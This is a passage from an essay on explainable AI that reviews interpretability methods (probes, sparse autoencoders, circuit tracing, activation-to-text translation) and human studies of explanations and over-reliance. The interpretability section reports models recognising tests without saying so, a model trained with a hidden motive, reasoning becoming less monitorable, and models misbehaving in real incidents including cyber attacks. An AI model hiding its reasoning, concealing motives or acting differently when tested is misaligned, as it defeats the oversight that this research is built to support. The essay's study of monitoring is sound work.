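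Reasoning text may also become less informative without any such accident. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (December 2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This weakens the argument that a long problem forces a model to write out its steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

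A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence about a decision, especially when it includes something damaging, but an omission proves little. Outsiders often can't read it, since several companies show users only a summary.

### Probes

Each layer of a language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and passes it to the next layer. Anything the model works out without writing it down must be somewhere in these lists. The simplest way to look for it is a probe. To find out whether the bank's model has registered a late payment, a researcher collects activations from files with and without one, then fits a weighted sum that tells them apart:

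p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Once the weights are fitted, running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes h.

To train a probe, the researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. *LatentQA* points out that an ordinary probe also gives only a number or a single token. It instead trains a second language model to answer open questions about activations, using a purpose-built dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. Neither method shows that the model used the information. A probe might recover an applicant's age from the activations with perfect accuracy even though age had no effect on the model's decision to refuse the application. To test whether age had an effect, the researcher would have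 to change the activation and see whether the decision changed.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples. It measures how the model's later computation responds to small changes in a middle-layer activation and averages these measurements over many positions in many texts. It then uses the average to turn an activation into a list of words. The averages can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved them by sorting activations into clusters and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. Their version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably and still needs little compute, with one fixed table of numbers per layer. However, the output is still a list of words, and the reader has to guess how they fit together.

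### Sparse autoencoders

Another approach is to find all the concepts a network uses without choosing them in advance. Neurons, the individual units of a network, are the obvious place to start, but many of them seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

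The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the network must store the three facts about our applicant. It could represent low income as (1, 0), high debt as (−0.5, 0.87) and a late payment as (−0.5, −0.87). Each fact is easy to recognise on its own, although neither number stands for any one of them. But the three add up to (0, 0), so an applicant with all three problems would look the same as one with none. The scheme works only if few of the stored concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most texts have nothing to do with most concepts.

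A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · h + cᵢ), ĥ = a + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each value fᵢ measures how strongly one candidate concept is present, and dᵢ is the direction that concept adds to the activation. The vector uᵢ and the constant cᵢ determine when the concept registers, and a is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

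average of [ ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ]

where the directions dᵢ have a fixed length. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it expensive to use many concepts at once. With a larger λ the lists are shorter and easier to read, but the reconstruction is worse. Researchers call the resulting concepts "features". They are patterns inside the network rather than inputs to it, so "internal features" is a clearer name.

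Anthropic also calls the approach "dictionary learning", and its *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples of the concepts it can locate. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the company's researchers applied the approach to one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million internal features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. When the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the feature affected the model's behaviour.

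Training a language model doesn't produce labels for its internal features, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls this infeasible by hand, so it describes software in which language models, which are themselves black boxes, write and test the labels.

### How much the autoencoders miss

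The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. They also missed some concepts that the model had. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found internal features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder.

The share of variance an autoencoder reconstructs is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour it captures. A stricter test replaces the real activations with the reconstructed ones and measures how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing. Even a small increase in prediction error can represent a loss this large, because a good model needs enormous amounts of training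 to reduce its error slightly. The estimate was for a single layer, and following a computation through the network requires replacing activations at several. The exact fraction is uncertain because it relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and autoencoders have improved since then.

Finding the missing concepts would require larger autoencoders. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, each internal feature needs about 10,000 parameters, half to detect it and half to rebuild it. An autoencoder with 34 million features would have 340 billion parameters, for one layer. Larger autoencoders also need more training data. Anthropic reported that its engineers could at first shuffle the stored activations on a single graphics processor, but later had far too many to fit in memory. The company said in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024) that finding a full set of features with its methods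 of the time would take vastly more computing than training the model had.

The limit in that statement may not be permanent, and Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the premise behind it. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early evidence, which came largely from one old image model with design problems in its later layers. After ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. If so, researchers could study a network directly, without the cost of a second one.

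Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous testingthewaters, cites a supporting result from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. But nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their models, whose designs are secret. And even if every neuron had a clear meaning, researchers would still have to work out how millions of them combine to produce one answer.

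### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a set of internal features and the connections through which they produce an output. To trace a circuit, researchers replace part of the network with a more readable substitute built from such features, run a prompt through it, and compute how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then discard the weak connections. This is also a form of attribution, but it scores the intermediate steps as well as the input words.

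In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the model's internal features showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment shows that the model used the intermediate step, which a score for the importance of the word "Dallas" could not have shown.

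The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew the published examples from those successes. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the method captured only a fraction of the total computation even on short, simple prompts, and some of what it found could have been an artefact of the substitute network. It took a few hours of human effort to understand a circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. An assessment of our loan applicant would run to hundreds of words, each with its own graph.

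In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that replaces the long list of internal features with ordinary prose. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two copies together to minimise the same reconstruction error as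 before, ‖h − ĥ‖², and report

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first train the copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variance is still missing from the description.

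This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

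The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of an activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the original activation. The model then usually ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". However, the researchers put the success rate of such interventions at only about half, and some of the new lines made little sense.

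The tool has helped to explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model started writing in it, as though the user's English were a translation. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In another case, the model ignored a calculator that the researchers had rigged to give 492 instead of 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer, and circuit tracing confirmed this.

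The descriptions can also show what a model's reasoning text omits. Anthropic used them to examine tests of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code. In 16 per cent of the tests, at least one of 50 sampled descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of coding problems and under 1 per cent in conversations with real users. No one can check these figures directly, because no independent record exists of what the model had registered, but they moved in the expected direction when the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic.

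In a harder trial, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without seeing the training data that caused it. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, so it can't certify that a model has no hidden motive.

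Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had read. They had no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning, the claims that matter for an explanation. Anthropic therefore treats a description as a hypothesis and tries to confirm it by other methods.

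Running the tool takes a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. If each description had 300 tokens, describing one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic says it is impractical to run the tool on every token of a long transcript or to use it for large-scale monitoring during training. Sampling 50 tokens per conversation, as in the tests above, is feasible but could miss a decisive moment.

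Lindsey's December 2026 update describes how these results have changed Anthropic's plans. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may become less informative, which makes inspecting activations directly more urgent. Another is that Claude and other models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyber attacks on real systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Translating activations into text is proving easier than mapping every mechanism. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line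 of defence.

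## Whether explanations help the people who get them

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Suppose the bank's model recommends a decision, and a loan officer sees the recommendation and an explanation before making the final decision. The explanation might help the officer understand the model, which a researcher could test by asking the officer to predict what the model will recommend for another applicant. It might raise the officer's trust in the model, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. It might improve reliance, so that the officer accepts more correct recommendations and fewer wrong ones. Or it might lead to better decisions, with fewer loans to people who default and fewer refusals of people who would have repaid.

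An explanation can achieve some of these without the others. Like the radiologists in the DARPA programme, an officer might become better at predicting the model's output than at judging the case. More trust helps an officer who has been ignoring good advice but harms one who already accepts the model's advice too readily. An officer who rightly doubts a recommendation, such as a loan of the wrong size, may still not know what to do instead.

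### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do all or part of the real task. For example, loan officers would decide on applications with and without explanations, and researchers would compare the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim say the test should also measure how much explanations written by people help, as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

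In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. These tests suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people can follow under time pressure. Choosing between two explanations is the weakest of the three tasks, because people may just pick the more plausible one.

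Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for how good an explanation is, without testing it on people. Examples include the penalties on the number of rules in a rule list and on active concepts in a sparse autoencoder, both based on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model. Without those experiments, an algorithm may be optimising something that makes no difference to readers.

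### How many papers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large research database for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "explainable AI". They found 18,254 papers, then narrowed these to 253 by searching for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

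The true share is almost certainly higher, because this method counts every paper outside the 253 as untested. The second search required "human" or "user" just before a word from a list that included "test", "evaluation" and "feedback" but not "study". It would have missed one of the best-known experiments in the field, which had 1,626 participants, because the abstract mentions only "user studies". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to just 7 per cent. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. That survey is probably a better guide, at least for those conferences, but one in five is still low for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people.

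Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the prediction. With one exception, both versions gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, so differences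 in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

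To see whether people would catch a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for how few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. The reason was visible in the model's weights, yet people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth.

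The likely reason is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note when an apartment was unusual, and showing them the weights did almost no harm. A bank could likewise ask its officers for their own view before showing them the model's, and flag unusual applications.

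The test for mistakes used only two odd apartments, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen at work. But it complicates Rudin's case for readable models, because this model was about as easy to read as a scorecard, and being able to read it made people worse at noticing an error.

The gain in understanding has held up better. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people who checked features against thresholds one after another correctly predicted an AI's output 75 per cent of the time with an explanation and 63 per cent without one. On a second data set, the figures were 72 and 66 per cent. Working out what would change the output was harder. People who went by whatever came to mind most easily got this right in a fifth to a third of cases, and explanations made no clear difference.

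### Explanations and over-reliance

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people who saw the AI's advice with explanations 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not they understood its advice, and leaving the decision to the AI would have raised the score further.

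For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person working with a model is

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)

where a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and w is the share of its wrong ones that the person accepts. Suppose our loan officer gets 84 correct recommendations and 16 wrong ones. Without explanations, the officer accepts 80 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, which makes 80 + 8 = 88 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 82 and 11, which makes 82 + 5 = 87. The explanations have increased the officer's agreement with the model and slightly worsened the decisions. Accepting more of the wrong recommendations is called over-reliance.

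Bansal and colleagues tested for this with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Some participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and others answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people did each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence reached 89 per cent, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation, which the researchers identified with LIME, people scored 88 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

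The other two tasks gave the same overall result. On the law questions, the recommendation and confidence score raised accuracy by a fifth over people working alone, and explanations brought no significant further improvement. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, highlighting helped people even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on it less.

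The researchers also tried having the AI argue for both its first and second choices whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often when it was unsure, as intended. But knowing that a recommendation was doubtful didn't tell them which answer was right, and their decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

An AI's accuracy seems to affect how accurately people decide much more than its explanations do. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), differences in the AI's accuracy accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in participants' accuracy, while adding an explanation to the AI's prediction had no significant effect.

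Feeling that they understand a system can lead people to rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports that explanations increased people's trust and their sense of understanding, which partly accounted for their greater over-reliance. People who did better on a test of which features mattered also made better decisions. Explanations from language models are especially risky because they are so fluent. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking the logic. It suggests offering explanations mainly when a user's trust is low, since a user who is too sceptical has more to gain from being persuaded.

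### What the meta-analyses found

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. In comparisons with 4,589 participants, people did better with an AI that explained its advice than with no help, but this result doesn't separate the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the advice. In comparisons with 7,706 participants, everyone got the advice and only some people got the explanation. The explanation added a small gain.

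The benefit may be smaller than the average suggests, because Haag found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, such as selective reporting of results. The type of explanation made no significant difference. At least one type might have been expected to stand out, since attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples address quite different questions, but 27 articles may be too few to show it.

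The evidence on trust is more favourable. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that explanations affect people's attitude to a system more reliably than they affect the quality of people's decisions. That might satisfy a firm that wants customers to trust its system, whether or not the system is trustworthy.

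### Poor explanations or artificial tasks

Defenders of explainable AI can reply that these experiments tested bad explanations. Attributions have formal flaws, so it would be surprising if they always helped. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, participants were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to match the AI's behaviour, and they asked for better explanations. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) reports an experiment with 136 people in which flawed explanations affected both how much participants relied on an AI and how well they performed with it.

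Bansal and colleagues tried to test this reply by having a person write the explanations. On the reviews, these were not significantly better than the ones from LIME. On the law questions, where a person wrote every explanation, they gave no significant gain over the confidence score. But the writer's job was to make a convincing case for an answer, including wrong answers the AI had chosen. These explanations were justifications, in the sense used earlier, and had no connection with what the AI had computed. The result shows that better arguments don't help people detect errors, but not that more faithful explanations would fail.

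The apartment experiments are stronger evidence against the reply. The weights were a completely faithful explanation of a very simple model, yet people who saw them did worse on the unusual apartment. A note about the apartment fixed this problem, but better methods of explanation would not have.

The complaint that the tasks were artificial has more support. Most participants in these experiments were online workers with no professional stake in the answer. On the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues paid five cents for each correct decision, plus a bonus for high overall accuracy, and people took about 17 seconds per review. A loan officer has more time, more training and more to lose. The DARPA programme found that explanations helped only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and judging a beer review probably isn't that hard.

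People at work can also learn from their mistakes. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned whether their decisions were right. Only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed with experience. Explanations might be more useful once people have seen which kinds tend to accompany errors. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every review and still found no benefit, but their participants spent only about 13 minutes on the experiment.

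Good explanations could still help trained people over months of real work, but a bank can't assume from this evidence that they will. It would have to test its explanations on its own officers. The experiments also provide almost no evidence about whether explanations help our refused applicant, who isn't choosing whether to accept a recommendation.

### When an explanation discourages an appeal

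In a recent experiment, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked in general, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 4.22 with an explanation and 2.82 without one, and emotional trust was 3.60 with an explanation and 2.72 without. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked in general, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

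The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it probably is, since appeals are expensive and trust makes rulings easier to enforce. For the person who lost, it depends on whether the ruling was right. Someone with no chance of winning an appeal saves time and money by not bringing one, but someone with a good case loses what may be the only way to correct the mistake. The reported results don't separate these two groups, so they can't show whether the explanations helped the people who lost.

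The participants may not have been judging their cases more accurately. An explanation of how the AI works in general contains nothing about a particular case, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 points for an explanation of the recommendation itself. A general explanation could reasonably persuade people that errors are rare, but according to ResponseSource, explanations increased trust mainly because people felt respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the effect. Respect is valuable, but a court can treat someone respectfully and still decide their case wrongly.

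These cases were imagined, and people may behave differently when they have really lost. But *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a survey of 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases, suggests that the pattern extends to real ones. Defendants who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. The survey can't show that feeling fairly treated caused these attitudes, since defendants who accepted the outcome may have judged their treatment more kindly.

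*Algorithms in the court* distinguishes the fairness of a procedure from the public's perception of it, and notes that legal scholars have long valued fair procedure as a way to keep litigants satisfied and cooperative. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation from June 2026, instead asks how a right to an explanation could help litigants challenge evidence and arguments that depend on AI. An explanation that served this purpose would make people less likely to appeal a sound ruling and more likely to appeal a flawed one. Researchers could test this by putting a detectable error into some of the imagined rulings and checking whether the explanation helps people find it.

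## The argument that adequate explanations cannot yet be given

Many people affected by an AI decision get no explanation at all, good or bad. The capability argument attributes this to the limits of present technique:

1. The systems that go unexplained are too complex for anyone to read.
2. No method gives an account of such a system that is both faithful and short enough to use.
3. An unfaithful account is not adequate.
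4. So adequate explanations are missing because nobody can yet give them.

The conclusion is about why explanations are missing, so it holds only if the systems that leave people without explanations are also the ones that are too complex to explain. A single system that nobody can explain isn't enough to support it.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises three reasons, distinguished by Jenna Burrell in 2016, why people can't tell how an algorithm reached its result. The owner may be keeping the system secret, the user may lack technical knowledge, or the model may combine so many variables that its method doesn't match human reasoning. Only the third reason supports the argument that adequate explanations cannot yet be given, since a bank can end secrecy by publishing its formula, and customers who can't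 read the formula can ask someone who can.

Some of the best-known disputes over unexplained systems did not arise from the systems' scale. By Rudin's account, COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and the algorithm behind England's 2020 exam grades was simple. A missing explanation is therefore poor evidence that a system is complex, though these two cases can't show that most unexplained systems are simple.

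Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, adapt Burrell's list and call a model inscrutable when people can no longer work out in their heads what it would do with different inputs. Working this out is easiest when there are few inputs and the output changes at a steady rate with each one, always in the same direction and without sudden jumps. The loan model meets most of these conditions, because it has three inputs and each problem always lowers the score. But the effect of low income depends on debt, and the decision jumps from refusal to approval at the cut-off.

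Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutability from nonintuitiveness, a problem people often confuse with it. A nonintuitive model can be readable and still depend on a pattern that makes no sense to anyone. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people by the fruit they eat for breakfast. A marketer could explain that rule accurately in one sentence, and the customer would still wonder what fruit has to do with shoes. Better techniques for reading models won't help, because the model is already clear. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model and which alternatives they rejected, so that others can judge whether its rules are reasonable.

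### Explanation as compression

Some systems are too complex to read, and the argument that nobody can summarise them faithfully starts from the limits on how much a person can take in. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation as a form of compression. An explanation can contain only as much information as a reader can absorb, but models have no similar limit. As models grow, a readable explanation must leave out more and more of what went into each prediction. Pictures can convey more than text, but they raise the limit only a little. Sarkar concludes that explainability may never catch up with model complexity.

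Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a version of this. Rao measures the complexity of a function by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation g is a simpler function that imitates the model f, and people can follow it only if K(g) is no more than some limit k. The smallest error that any such explanation can achieve is

ε(k) = min { error(f, g) : K(g) ≤ k }

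The worst-case error over all inputs is above zero whenever k is smaller than K(f). If g matched f on every input, the two would be the same function, so a program of length at most k that computes g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than k.

If the loan example used three yes-or-no features, there would be eight kinds of applicant, and eight bits could record any lending policy. With 30 features, there would be more than a billion kinds of applicant, and a policy with no pattern would take more than a billion bits to record. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds 24,000 bits, which is far too few for such a policy.

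Real banks, however, lend according to patterns. The theorem depends on the complexity of what a model does, which can be far lower than its size suggests. If a network with a million parameters has learned to do exactly what the bank's three-line rule list does, those three lines explain its decisions perfectly. Sarkar therefore concludes too quickly that explanations of models with more parameters lose more detail. The theorem also allows an explanation that is wrong about only one applicant in a billion, and it covers only explanations that imitate the whole model. Someone refused a loan is asking about one case, and Rao proves that local explanations can be much simpler and still accurate for the cases that matter.

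The practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. Attributions may not show how a flexible model responds to small changes, and methods for looking inside language models recover only part of the computation. Still, a counterfactual explanation can be one sentence long, and running the model once can confirm it. Explanations of a complex model can therefore be both short and faithful if they cover only part of what it does.

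### Opacity as a choice

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, thinks it is a mistake to look for understanding in a system's mechanism. People can instead learn what its builders designed it to do, what requirements they set, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result, and can study its inputs, outputs and effects. Anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for some purpose, and so has reasons they could disclose. Advertising companies may be unable to say why one person saw one advertisement, but they measure closely whether people click. Kroll considers this inability a design choice. Kroll blames opacity on the power that those who control a system have over those it affects, and considers it malpractice to use a system without understanding it well enough for its purpose.

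COMPAS shows how much outsiders can learn without seeing the formula. ProPublica compared the scores with later arrests and found that the system wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Kroll points out that this follows from differences in arrest rates together with a design requirement, that a score should correspond to the same risk for everyone. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, 60 per cent of those with a high-risk rating and 20 per cent of those with a low-risk rating are arrested again:

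| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rating | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk rating, no new arrest | 20 | 8 |
| Low-risk rating, no new arrest | 40 | 64 |
| Share of people with no new arrest who had a high-risk rating | 33% | 11% |

A rating indicates the same risk in both groups, yet people in group A who stay out of trouble are three times as likely to have had a high-risk rating as those in group B. No explanation of one defendant's score would reveal this difference.

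Partly for this reason, Kroll also rejects an individual right to explanation as the remedy. In Kroll's view, such a right ignores effects on groups, doesn't give people a real understanding of their own cases, and leaves firms' power over them unchanged. Kroll would prefer a policy that requires firms to disclose their assumptions, design choices and reasons for considering a system adequate.

That would help a regulator more than our loan applicant, who could read every record of the bank's design process without learning whether the late payment on file was a mistake. Kroll also concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, so the reply doesn't refute the claim that nobody can explain them in detail. The reply is strongest against organisations that use complexity as an excuse. A bank that could have used a scorecard can't blame the complexity of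 the network it chose instead. The reply is weaker where no simpler system can do the job.

### Explanations that serve a task

Some philosophers reject the seemingly obvious premise that an unfaithful account is inadequate. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that many machine learning models make it impossible to meet the usual condition that an explanation be true. Páez would relax the condition and focus on whether people come to understand the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) also favours a pragmatic theory, on which an explanation has to be a good answer for a particular audience. But it raises the question of why we should not hypnotise cancer doctors if the aim is just to make more of them trust an AI's diagnoses.

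Everyday explanations suggest that a short explanation has to leave things out but should still be true, which is a better standard. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who was late because the bus was cancelled and they had to walk. This explanation omits almost everything that happened in the employee's brain that morning, but it is enough for a manager who wants to know whether the employee was at fault. If the employee had invented the cancellation, the explanation would be just as short and convincing, but worthless.

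A true explanation can mislead by what it omits. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have got it with a higher salary, or with the same salary if they had been white. Mentioning only the salary would be accurate but would hide the discrimination. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) accepts that a complete list of counterfactuals may be too long for anyone to grasp, so someone has to choose which ones to include. But it holds that a fair explanation must do more than clear up the applicant's confusion. In its loan example, one of the proposed constraints would force the bank to disclose that the applicant would have got the loan on the same salary if they had been white.

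How faithful an explanation needs to be may depend on its use. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that a doctor making a diagnosis needs faithful explanations, while a student learning interactively needs plausible ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) considers faithfulness necessary for most uses, particularly when people treat an explanation as evidence of why the model did something. Without a faithful explanation, a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs could rely on it for the wrong reasons. The student is hardly an exception, because someone who asks a chatbot why young children shouldn't take tetracycline needs a true answer about the drug, not an explanation of the chatbot.

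The capability argument therefore depends on two meanings of "faithful". If a faithful account must be complete, no short account of a very complex model is faithful, but an incomplete account can still be adequate. If a faithful account only has to be true and not misleading about what the person needs to know, an unfaithful account is inadequate, but a short faithful one may be available. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what each person needs to know and whether anyone can find it out.

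### Validation instead of explanation

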